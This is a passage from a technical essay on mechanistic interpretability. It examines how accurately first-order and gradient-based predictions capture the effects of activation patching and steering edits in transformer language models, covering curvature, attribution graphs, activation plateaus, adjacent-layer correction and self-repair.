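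In a real network, patching one direction in a layer can also have a far larger effect than patching the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a direction that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in an MLP layer reduced a logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8 per cent.

That comparison misses some cases. In one artificial example, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole vector. Limiting the size of the edit doesn't help either, because the copied component is never longer than the full difference between the two prompts.

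Makelov, Lange and Nanda consider the residual stream less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP layer. This is plausible because an MLP's hidden layer is usually several times wider than the stream, so its output weights must map many directions to zero. A vector added to the stream also has a direct path to the logits. Still, *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching even the residual-stream direction the three regard as faithful to the model has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

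Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad. It also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

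The dispute is mainly about what a successful patch explains. The patch changes the output whichever side is right, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model. Many directions from deep causal transcoding overcame refusal, and they may be useful for control even though ablating most of them had no such effect. Extrapolating from a patch is riskier. A dormant direction varies little on ordinary prompts, so the effect of patching it there gives little reason to expect the same effect elsewhere.

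SAE training should give features some protection against dormant components, which are directions the residual stream hardly varies along in normal use, because it penalises a decoder vector for adding anything to the reconstruction that isn't in the data. This penalty doesn't apply to directions chosen only for their effect on the output, so it is worth measuring how much the stream normally varies along them before taking a large effect as evidence that the model uses them.

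## How far a first-order prediction holds as the edit grows

Changing what a model writes usually takes a large edit, but the gradient predictions that Guo, Li and Chen tested were no longer usable at five times a feature's maximum activation. How large an edit can get before the prediction fails depends on how strongly the output curves along the chosen direction. Some tools avoid this curvature by holding parts of the model fixed, but that causes a different error that remains however small the edit is.

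### The Taylor expansion and its remainder

Suppose we steer along a unit direction $\hat d$ with strength $\alpha$ on a single prompt. If the output is a smooth function of the stream, then

$$y(x+\alpha\hat d) = y(x) + \alpha g + \tfrac12\alpha^2 c + R(\alpha), \qquad g = \nabla y(x)\cdot\hat d, \quad c = \hat d^{\top} H \hat d,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $y$ at $x$. The term $y(x)$ is the output of the unedited run, and $\alpha g$ is the first-order prediction. The curvature term $\tfrac12\alpha^2 c$ has the same sign for positive and negative $\alpha$, so it strengthens the effect of steering one way and weakens it the other way. $R(\alpha)$ contains the terms of third order and above.

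The runs for a central difference also give an estimate of the curvature:

$$c \approx \frac{y(x+h\hat d) - 2y(x) + y(x-h\hat d)}{h^2}.$$

Taylor's theorem also limits the total error of the first-order prediction. If $M$ is the largest absolute curvature anywhere between the unedited and the edited state, then

$$\big|\,y(x+\alpha\hat d) - y(x) - \alpha g\,\big| \le \tfrac12 M\alpha^2 .$$

Suppose the example feature, which has a gain of 0.05 logits per unit, has an $M$ of 0.01 logits per squared unit. At $\alpha = 1$ the prediction is 0.05 logits and the error is at most 0.005, or 10 per cent. At $\alpha = 6$ the prediction is 0.3 logits and the error can reach 0.18, or 60 per cent. For a direction with the same $M$ and a tenth of the gain, the prediction could be wrong by 100 per cent at $\alpha = 1$. In practice, one can only estimate $M$ from samples, because it depends on the curvature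 at every point along the path of the edit.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use a bound of this kind to derive steering vectors from fine-tuning. They multiply a learned change in the model's weights by a strength $s$, differentiate a layer's activations with respect to $s$, and average the derivative over many activation samples. The error for each sample is at most proportional to $s^2$ times the size of the Hessian. They therefore add correction terms to the weight changes, fitted partly to reduce the curvature, and report that this makes the steering vectors more accurate. The usual SAE training loss does not penalise curvature, so it does not favour directions with a linear response.

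### Where the curvature comes from

Normalisation alone is enough to bend the response. Take the stream vector $h = (0,1)$ and add $a$ times the perpendicular direction $d = (1,0)$. Dividing the result by its length leaves

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

in the first entry. (Dividing by the root mean square would only add a constant factor.) The slope at $a = 0$ is 1, so the linear prediction is $a$ itself. The actual values are 0.0995, 0.707 and 0.981 at $a = 0.1$, 1 and 5. However long the edit becomes, this entry can't exceed 1.

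Since the stream vector $h$ has length 1, $a$ is the length of the edit relative to $h$. The linear prediction is too high by about 0.5% when $a = 0.1$, 12% when $a = 0.5$, and 41% when $a = 1$.

The second entry, which holds what was in the stream before the edit, becomes $1/\sqrt{1+a^2}$. Its slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so the first-order prediction is no change. At $a = 5$ it has fallen to 0.196, so the next layer receives only about a fifth of the original content. This may be one reason clamping features to extreme values makes a model produce nonsense.

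The attention softmax also levels off. Suppose a head splits its weight equally between two positions, and an edit raises the score of one of them by $a$. That position's weight rises by $\sigma(a) - \tfrac12$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function. The slope at zero is ¼, so the first-order prediction of the rise is $a/4$.

A gated MLP's output can grow faster than the first-order prediction, because the MLP multiplies two projections of the residual stream. If both projections start at 1 and the edit raises each by $a$, their product rises by $(1+a)^2 - 1 = 2a + a^2$, while the first-order prediction is $2a$. This example omits the activation function on one of the projections, which adds its own curvature.

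| Step $a$ | Normalisation: predicted, actual | Attention weight: predicted, actual | Gated product: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0995 | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.2, 0.21 |
| 1 | 1, 0.707 | 0.25, 0.231 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 5, 0.981 | 1.25, 0.493 | 10, 35 |

The accuracy of the prediction depends on the starting point as well as the size of the edit. If the edited position starts with an attention score five units below the other position's, it receives only 0.7 per cent of the attention. Raising its score by 5 brings its weight to one half, but the slope at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.033, about one-fifteenth of the actual rise. An early edit can therefore have almost no effect while it is small and still redirect a head once it is large enough.

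An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. An edit at one earlier position changes only the key in a later position's score, but an edit at every position changes both the query and the key, which adds a term in $a^2$ to the score.

Curvature accumulates across layers. If one layer computes $z = p(a)$ and the next computes $y = q(z)$, the second derivative of the whole is

$$y'' = q''(z)\,p'(a)^2 + q'(z)\,p''(a).$$

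The effect of the later layer's curvature scales with the square of the slope before it, so that curvature has a larger effect on directions that the early layers amplify. These examples leave out flat stretches in the response and later layers that partly cancel the edit.

### Linear maps that match the output but not its slope

One can replace a curved function by a linear map that gives the right output on one prompt. Such a map may look like a derivative, but it has a different slope. The Swish activation function, which Llama models use in their MLPs, computes $x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 1$ its value is 0.731. If we hold the sigmoid at $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, the function becomes $0.731x$, which is linear and correct at $x = 1$. The true slope also includes the change in the sigmoid:

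$$\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928.$$

Raising $x$ by 0.1 changes the actual output by 0.094. The derivative predicts a change of 0.093, and the frozen map predicts 0.073. As the step shrinks, the derivative's relative error goes to zero, but the frozen map's prediction stays 21 per cent too low.

A linear map that keeps the normalisation divisor frozen can predict a change where there is none. If the residual stream vector becomes 10 per cent longer without changing direction, the normalised vector stays the same, but the map predicts that every entry will grow by 10 per cent in magnitude.

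In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) applies this kind of freezing to a whole model. For a given input sequence, he treats the normalisation divisors, the non-linear part of each activation function and the attention weights as constants while differentiating. Multiplying the resulting "detached Jacobian" by the input embeddings reproduces the model's final vector, with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. He shows this for several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

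The ordinary Jacobian fails this test, as expected, because multiplying it by the input gives back the output only for functions whose output doubles when their input doubles. The output of normalisation does not depend on the length of its input, so its ordinary Jacobian times the input is zero. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where he computed it, not at nearby inputs. It can describe how the model composed one output, for example by showing which tokens its main directions resemble. It does not measure how strongly the output responds to an edit, and its near-perfect reconstruction is not evidence that a steering effect will be proportional to the size of the edit.

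### Attribution graphs and how their predictions were tested

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to later features and to the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that reads the stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from that layer on. They hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt. The contribution of a source feature to a target feature is then

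$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two. The sum of the contributions that reach a feature is its input before the activation threshold. In this simplified model, the features' thresholds are the only non-linear steps left.

Ameisen and colleagues add the dictionary's reconstruction errors back as constants, so the simplified model matches every activation and logit of the real one on that prompt. Because this match holds by construction, as with the detached Jacobian, they tested the graphs by perturbing features in the real model.

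One test on 20 prompts ablated every feature in the graph and measured the relative change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's predicted influence was 0.72. The comparison used absolute values, so it shows that the graph can pick out strong connections but not that it gets their signs right.

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in an 18-layer research model and in its simplified version, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity of the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of exactly 0.4, so the sizes were probably about right at that point. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, and were far worse in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect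 that the frozen normalisation is the cause. This fits the two-entry example, where a real divisor would have grown with the edit and limited its effect.

Larger edits still gave recognisable results. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, an edit twice as large as an ablation, changed the answer to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9 and keeps the original tens digit. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Such experiments support the general layout of a graph more than they support its numbers.

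All of these tests also held the attention weights fixed in the real model, so they can't reveal errors caused by changes in attention. When the model answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traced the answer to features on the correct option but didn't show how attention had singled out that option. The missing paths can have a first-order effect, so a smaller edit would not remove the error.

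### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

Sparse feature circuits are graphs of SAE features joined by their estimated effects, and they too need an estimate for thousands of features at once. Attribution patching uses the gradient at the unedited state to estimate the effect of patching each feature from another prompt:

$$\widehat{\Delta y}_i = \big(f_i(\tilde x) - f_i(x)\big)\;\nabla y(x)\cdot d_i .$$

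The gradient here is the ordinary one, which includes changes in attention and normalisation, so the estimate becomes exact as the difference between the activations approaches zero.

Integrated gradients reduce the error for larger differences by averaging the gradient along the path. For any smooth output,

$$y(x+\delta) - y(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla y(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\; dt ,$$

so the average slope along the whole edit gives its exact effect. In practice, one adds a few increasing fractions of the edit, runs a backward pass at each, and takes the mean. In the normalisation example with $a = 5$, the slope at the start predicts 5. Averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced midpoints gives 0.981, the correct value to three decimal places.

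Evaluating the gradient at ten points along the path takes ten backward passes, however many features there are, provided that all features move together. But moving them together changes what the estimates measure. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, $y = f_1 f_2$, both equal to 1. Ablating either one or both lowers the output by 1. The gradient gives −1 for each feature, which is right for a single ablation but adds up to −2 for both. Integrated gradients along the joint path give −0.5 for each, which adds up to the correct total but is wrong for a single ablation. For someone who plans to edit one feature, a path that moves only that feature would give a better estimate, but would take ten backward passes per feature.

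A second-order correction adds the curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the first-order prediction. This doesn't require the full Hessian, since differentiating the slope $\nabla y\cdot\delta$ once more gives the product $H\delta$. In the two-activation example, the corrected prediction for removing both is $-2 + 1 = -1$, which is exact. But each feature's correction needs its own Hessian product, so the method loses much of the compute it saved over real interventions.

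Adding higher-order terms does not always improve the prediction for large edits. In the normalisation example, the second-order term is zero and the next term is $-a^3/2$. For $a = 0.5$, including it changes the prediction from 0.5 to 0.4375, closer to the true 0.447. For $a = 5$, it changes the prediction from 5 to −57.5. The full series converges only for edits shorter than the stream vector. For longer edits, running the model at intermediate points is a better use of compute than calculating higher derivatives at the starting point.

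### Small steps and sums of two edits

If we add two edits at once, the first-order prediction is the sum of their separate effects. The leading error is an interaction term:

$$\Delta y(\delta_1+\delta_2) - \Delta y(\delta_1) - \Delta y(\delta_2) \approx \delta_1^{\top} H\, \delta_2 .$$

Even if the effect of each of two edits is proportional to its size, their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. For example, the product $f_1 f_2$ is linear in each activation, but increasing both by $a$ changes it by $a^2$ more than the sum of the two separate changes. Measuring each feature's response curve on its own therefore doesn't show whether their effects add.

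Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested in GPT-2 whether the response to an edit stays linear as the edit grows and whether the responses to two edits add. Their prompt listed countries and capitals and ended with "The capital of Spain is", and they measured the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". At layer 7 and the last token, they added two directions, separately and together, with increasing amplitude. They compared each response with a straight line fitted near zero, and the joint response with the sum of the separate ones. Over the amplitudes shown, both relative errors were mostly below 0.2. They did not rescale the joint edit, so it was about 1.4 times as long as either single edit, and the extra length may account for some of its error.

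An error of up to 20 per cent is small enough for many purposes, but this result comes from one position in one prompt. The amplitudes are also not given as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector, so the range is hard to apply to another layer. When Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez compared gradient predictions with measured effects at other layers and positions, most predictions were close to the measured effects, but their examples include one strongly non-linear response. Some of the large relative errors are less worrying, because dividing by an effect close to zero inflates them.

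In one test, the linear response at an intermediate layer was added to a clean run, and the later layers processed it from there. The result was closest to that of a run with the edit applied directly when the edit's amplitude was intermediate. Large edits departed from linearity, and the effects of very small ones were hard to measure reliably.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, report that a linear description fits larger models better. For each of ten text-classification datasets, they took the difference between the two classes' average activations at each layer and scaled it to unit length. Adding this vector at the last token changes a concept score, which they read from the final state along the same kind of direction. To predict which layers would respond most strongly, they projected each layer's Jacobian onto 32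 dimensions and multiplied the resulting matrices. They compared these predictions with the effects they measured using steps of 0.1 in both directions. The table gives the average agreement between the predicted and measured gains across layers.

| Model | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

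This result is impressive as compression, but it is only weak evidence of how far one can push an edit. The exact derivative should match the measured effect of such a small step in all three models, so the smaller models' lower scores probably come mainly from the reduction to 32 dimensions. Agreement stayed high for steps between 0.01 and 0.5, but these are small steps, and a central difference cancels the quadratic part of the response. The correlation across layers could also be perfect even if every predicted gain were twice the measured one. The trend rests on three models from one family, and nearly all of the improvement is between the last two.

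The same linear model helped distribute an edit over several layers. Its schedule often reached a given concept score with between a fifth and a half of the energy (the sum of the squared strengths) needed when using equal steps at every layer. The target shifts were at most 0.2 on the concept score, and Nettasinghe and Joseph did not test whether these shifts changed the model's generated text.

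### Edits large enough to change behaviour

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also used edits that do change the model's answer. For 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", they took the difference between the two stream vectors at the last token and added it to the run on the first prompt. In GPT-2-Small, the gradient predicted the change in the logit difference with a small median relative error over the amplitudes they tested. Adding the full difference moved the other country's capital towards the top of the ranking, and in GPT-2-Medium that capital often ranked first.

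This is better evidence than a tiny step would give, but the conditions favoured an accurate prediction. Only one block remained between the edit and the output, so few non-linear steps could bend the response. Adding the full difference also turns one natural stream vector into another, probably of similar length, so the normalisation divisor may change less than it would for a steering vector of the same size. Edits in earlier layers moved the answer only weakly, and the good predictions near the output don't show how accurate a gradient would be in those layers.

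Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, steer at every layer during text generation. Their method computes each block's Jacobian once, at an average activation, and uses these matrices to calculate how strongly to intervene. The method relies on the Jacobians being similar across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared 50 Jacobians per layer and found a similarity of about 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the early and late layers. In the middle layers it was around 0.5, even for prompts about the same concept.

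The similarity score compares only the output directions of a block's strongest responses, not the input directions that trigger them. For example, the matrices $u v^{\top}$ and $u w^{\top}$ get a perfect score even when $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular. In that case, an edit along $v$ has an effect under the first matrix but none under the second. The score also compares different prompts, whereas the accuracy of a first-order prediction depends on how the Jacobian changes along the path of the edit, so the response can be strongly curved even when scores are high.

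Skifstad and colleagues derive a bound on how far activations can deviate from their target, with an error term of the form $\tfrac12 L\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ at each layer. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual error stayed below the bound at every layer. But they estimated $L$ from the largest value in sampled runs of the same kind, so the result mainly shows that their estimate of $L$ was high enough, not that the error was small.

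The steering clearly changed behaviour. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations for 1,000 prompts, averaged over five trials. The middle column shows results for a simpler controller that uses the same targets and also measures the activations at each layer, but doesn't use Jacobians.

| Model | Unsteered | Feedback without Jacobians | Feedback with Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
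| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The Jacobians improved the controller, but feedback without them already removed most of the toxic text. At each layer, both controllers measure how far the activation is from its target and adjust the next edit, so they can correct for a wrong prediction. Adding a fixed vector once allows no such correction. The edits were large enough to matter, but the experiment did not compare their measured effects on the output with a first-order prediction. It shows that a linear model can be accurate enough to guide a controller, which requires less accuracy than predicting how much a single edit will change the logits.

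## How later layers damp or correct an edit

An edit may have little effect on the output because later layers shrink it, remove it or write something that offsets it. A first-order prediction can still be accurate in these cases. If later layers remove 60 per cent of every edit, the response is still proportional to the edit, and a gain computed with a backward pass already accounts for the reduction. The prediction fails if the layers don't respond to an edit until it reaches a certain size, or if they can remove only a limited amount.

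### Activation plateaus

In 2024, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research who signs as Stefan tested how GPT-2-Small responds to edits of increasing size. The inputs were ten-token pieces of web text, with the edit after the first block at the last token. The measure was the KL divergence between the edited and unedited predictions. Some runs rotated the stream vector without changing its length:

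$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\;\lVert x\rVert\, u ,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $x$. When $x$ came from real text and the direction was random, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. The edit is then $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ times as long as the stream vector, so this is a wide range. The flat stretch is called an activation plateau. Artificial starting vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, showed no plateau, and the output began to change at once.

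A flat start is weak evidence by itself, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change even if the logits respond proportionally. The comparison with artificial starting vectors is more informative, since both curves use the same measure. But those vectors are unlike anything the model normally processes, and Stefan warns that the result may mostly reflect GPT-2 behaving strangely on such inputs.

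The proposed explanation is that networks suppress interference between overlapping features, which could otherwise build up from layer to layer. Suppose a later layer does not respond to any feature reading below 0.2. An edit along one feature's direction reaches this threshold at length 0.2. A random unit vector in 768 dimensions typically gives a reading of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ on any given feature, and the largest of 20,000 such readings would be about 0.15. A random edit therefore has no effect until its length reaches about 1.4.

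In this example, the slope is zero below the threshold, so a gain measured there would not predict the effect of a larger edit. In a real transformer, the added vector also reaches the unembedding directly, so the slope can be nonzero.

The hypothesis predicts that the model will leave the plateau sooner along a feature's direction than along a random one. Stefan used the difference between two real activations as a rough substitute for a feature direction and found the expected result. In September 2024, after further work on baselines, Stefan expressed less confidence in this finding. The choice of baseline matters because random directions that ignored the covariance of real activations had much less effect than random directions that matched it. Almost any realistic direction would therefore seem unusually effective compared with the ones that ignored it.

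### Contrastive directions and SAE directions

In experiments from May 2026, researchers repeated the test on newer models with better candidates for feature directions. They rotated the stream at the last token after layer 2 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and after layer 7 in Qwen3-1.7B, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs. They measured the response as the Euclidean distance between edited and unedited activations at the second-to-last layer. Unlike KL divergence, this distance grows in proportion to the size of a small edit if the model responds linearly.

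The experiments compared three kinds of direction:

| Kind | Construction |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference between the mean activations of two classes of 30 matched prompts |
| SAE | Decoder directions of ten features that were strongly active on the prompt |
| Random | Difference between the activations of randomly chosen web texts |

The contrastive pairs were English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. The researchers tested each direction on ten prompts they had not used to build it. In every combination they tried, the model left the plateau at a much smaller angle along the contrastive direction than along the others. Most SAE directions behaved like random ones, whether the features were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class, or picked at random from the dictionary.

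The contrast remained when the edit was an addition instead of a rotation, and when the measure was KL divergence or cosine distance. It also remained at layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, although the plateaus were weaker there. The generated text changed at roughly the same angles at which the distance rose. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of Mandarin tokens peaked at around 80 per cent for a rotation of about 20 degrees, which moves the stream vector by about a third of its length.

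The researchers take these results as evidence against SAEs finding the features a model computes with. But a contrastive direction is unlikely to be a single feature. Replacing English with Mandarin changes many properties of a text at once, and an SAE would probably split them among several features, each covering only part of the shift. It would be fairer to compare the contrastive direction with a weighted sum of the SAE features that differ between the two classes. Measuring total distance at a late layer could also miss a feature that changes only a few logits. The edits were also made at early layers, where Liu and Deng found that almost no decoder directions in Llama-3.1-8B promoted a recognisable set of tokens.

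A short plateau also does not prove that a direction is a feature. The random directions here were differences between real activations, built in nearly the same way as the directions used as stand-ins for features in 2024. The results do suggest that steering from an early layer along one SAE direction will probably need a larger edit than steering along a difference of means. This agrees with tests by Chalnev and colleagues, in which mean-difference vectors steered Gemma-2-2B better than single decoder vectors.

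### Layers that oppose the layer before them

Plateaus describe the combined response of many layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at neighbouring layers in unedited runs. They recorded what each layer (attention and MLP together) adds to the residual stream and computed the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens.

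The cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If both contributions have the same length, a value of −0.2 means that the next layer removes a fifth of what the previous one wrote. Contributions of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or somewhat aligned. The negative similarity between adjacent layers was clearest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and it appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

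When Patrawala and colleagues paired contributions from different tokens, the average similarity was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so a fixed tendency of the two layers to write in opposite directions doesn't explain the figure. Training seems to produce the effect, since it began to appear only about a fifth of the way through the training of OLMo 7B. The effect can't be the only cause of plateaus, because it is absent from GPT-2, where Stefan first described them.

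Researchers tested whether a layer responds to the previous one by adding $\alpha a$ to the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, where $a$ is the previous layer's contribution. As $\alpha$ rose from −1 to 1, the cosine similarity between the next layer's contribution and $a$ fell almost linearly, meaning that the next layer opposed $a$ more strongly. At $\alpha = -1$, which removes the previous layer's contribution, the similarity was often positive, so the next layer partly replaced what was missing. The opposition began to weaken when $\alpha$ exceeded about 2.

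As an edit grows, the next layer's correction inevitably weakens somewhat relative to it, because normalisation limits how much that layer can subtract. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why Templeton and colleagues had to clamp features to as much as ten times their maximum activation, but they didn't test the idea, and they scaled whole layer contributions rather than single features.

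They also examined which parts of a contribution the next layer removes. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the next layer's contribution with respect to its input, so that a small edit $\delta$ becomes $(I + J)\,\delta$ after that layer. They computed the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$. For a unit eigenvector $u$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$,

$$u\cdot(I+J)\,u = 1 + \lambda .$$

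If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is −1, the next layer cancels the edit along its own direction, and if $\lambda = 0.5$, the edit grows by half. Among the 50 eigenvectors that made up the largest share of each contribution, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. For pairs of layers that didn't oppose each other, they clustered around zero. The next layer therefore removes some components and strengthens others, instead of shrinking the whole contribution evenly. Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but this hasn't been tested.

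An edit can vanish along its own direction and still have a large effect. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I+J)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer turns the edit into a perpendicular one three times as long, even though both eigenvalues of the symmetric part are −1, which suggests complete erasure. These eigenvalues measure only how much of the original direction survives, so they can't replace measuring the output.

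A linear prediction can capture this kind of correction when the edit is small. Patrawala and colleagues compared the next layer's actual response with the response predicted from the Jacobian in 46 cases. When the edit was less than a tenth of the previous layer's contribution, the error was consistently around 5 per cent of the response. A backward pass should therefore account for most of the correction at this scale. However, the test covers only one layer, and errors may add up over 20 or 30 layers. The edits were also all along the previous layer's own contribution, which may be easier to predict than an arbitrary SAE direction.

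The strength of the correction also depends on the token. In responses written by Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers opposed each other strongly at a newline, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts. A gain measured on ordinary words may therefore poorly predict the effect of an edit at the punctuation mark that ends a prompt.

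### How Jacobians compress an edit across layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the effect of many layers together. They computed each layer's Jacobian on 1,000 pieces of text, averaged it, and multiplied the averages from an injection layer $\ell$ to the last layer $L$:

$$P_\ell = G_L\, G_{L-1}\cdots G_\ell , \qquad G_k = I + J_k .$$

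The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $P_\ell$ give the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. To summarise how evenly it treats them, Fernando and Guitchounts used the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The result is 4,096 if the matrix stretches all 4,096 directions equally, and 1 if only one direction survives.

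In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. The effective rank was 5.9 for the 42 layers of Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. An untrained copy of OLMo had an effective rank of 326, so most of the compression comes from training, not the architecture.

A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has about 4 per cent of its length inside any given seven-dimensional subspace. If a few directions dominate the response as strongly as these figures indicate, most random edits will have a relatively small effect, even without a threshold. But this kind of compression can't produce a plateau, because a linear map's response is proportional to the size of the edit in every direction, even if it is much stronger in some directions than in others.

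Effective rank measures the relative sizes of singular values, so Fernando and Guitchounts overstate the result when they describe it as about seven directions surviving from start to finish. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 20, yet it doesn't shrink any of its 100 directions. A feature outside the few dominant directions may still have a usable gain.

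The averaging may also exaggerate the compression, because effects of opposite sign on different texts can cancel, as in the Jacobian lens. Such cancellation is plausible because Skifstad and colleagues found that Jacobians differ substantially between prompts in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. Fernando and Guitchounts also ran each block on a single token without its context, which excludes any effect an edit has through attention to other positions.

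### Self-repair after an ablation

Researchers knew that later layers compensate for edits before they studied this with SAE features. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They compared the total change in the logit of the model's preferred answer with the layer's direct effect, which is what its output contributes to that logit through the unembedding alone.

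For most prompts and layers, an ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests, even though it may also disrupt later layers. In the reported examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the ablation than before, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without randomly disabling components, which might otherwise have explained this redundancy.

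Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on individual attention heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 logits but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that the ablation raised the logit of the correct token.

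Some of this repair needs no later attention or MLP layer at all. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the final normalisation divisors before and after the ablation. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If the divisor falls so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no later component has changed its output.

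The normalisation divisor tends to fall because a head that supports the right answer often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the stream's vector. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, substituting its output from other text lowered the divisor in 91 per cent of cases, and substituting zeros lowered it in every case. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects.

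These experiments concern layers and heads, so their percentages may not apply to SAE features. But normalisation has the same effect whatever component wrote the removed vector. Ablating a feature that points roughly along the residual stream will shorten the stream, and normalisation will then amplify everything else in it.

### Resistance in generated text

While writing a long response, a model can also correct an edit's effect on its text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain how to do something, such as calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about body positions, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation, even though the steering was still active.

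One study tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and the three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using between 4,500 and 5,000 responses from each. It set the strength of each direction so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of responses, while each of the others did so in less than 1 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model, but size may not be the reason, because the models came from two families and were trained differently.

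To find features that contribute to this behaviour, McKenzie and colleagues compared SAE activations when questions were paired with their own answers and when they were paired with answers to other questions, yielding 26 features. The table shows the share of responses in which Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved, except in the last row, which covers all the models.

| Condition | Successful restarts |
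|---|---|
| Steering | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 selected features ablated | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features of similar activity ablated | 4.2% |
| Steering with vectors from Wikipedia articles | 3.6% |
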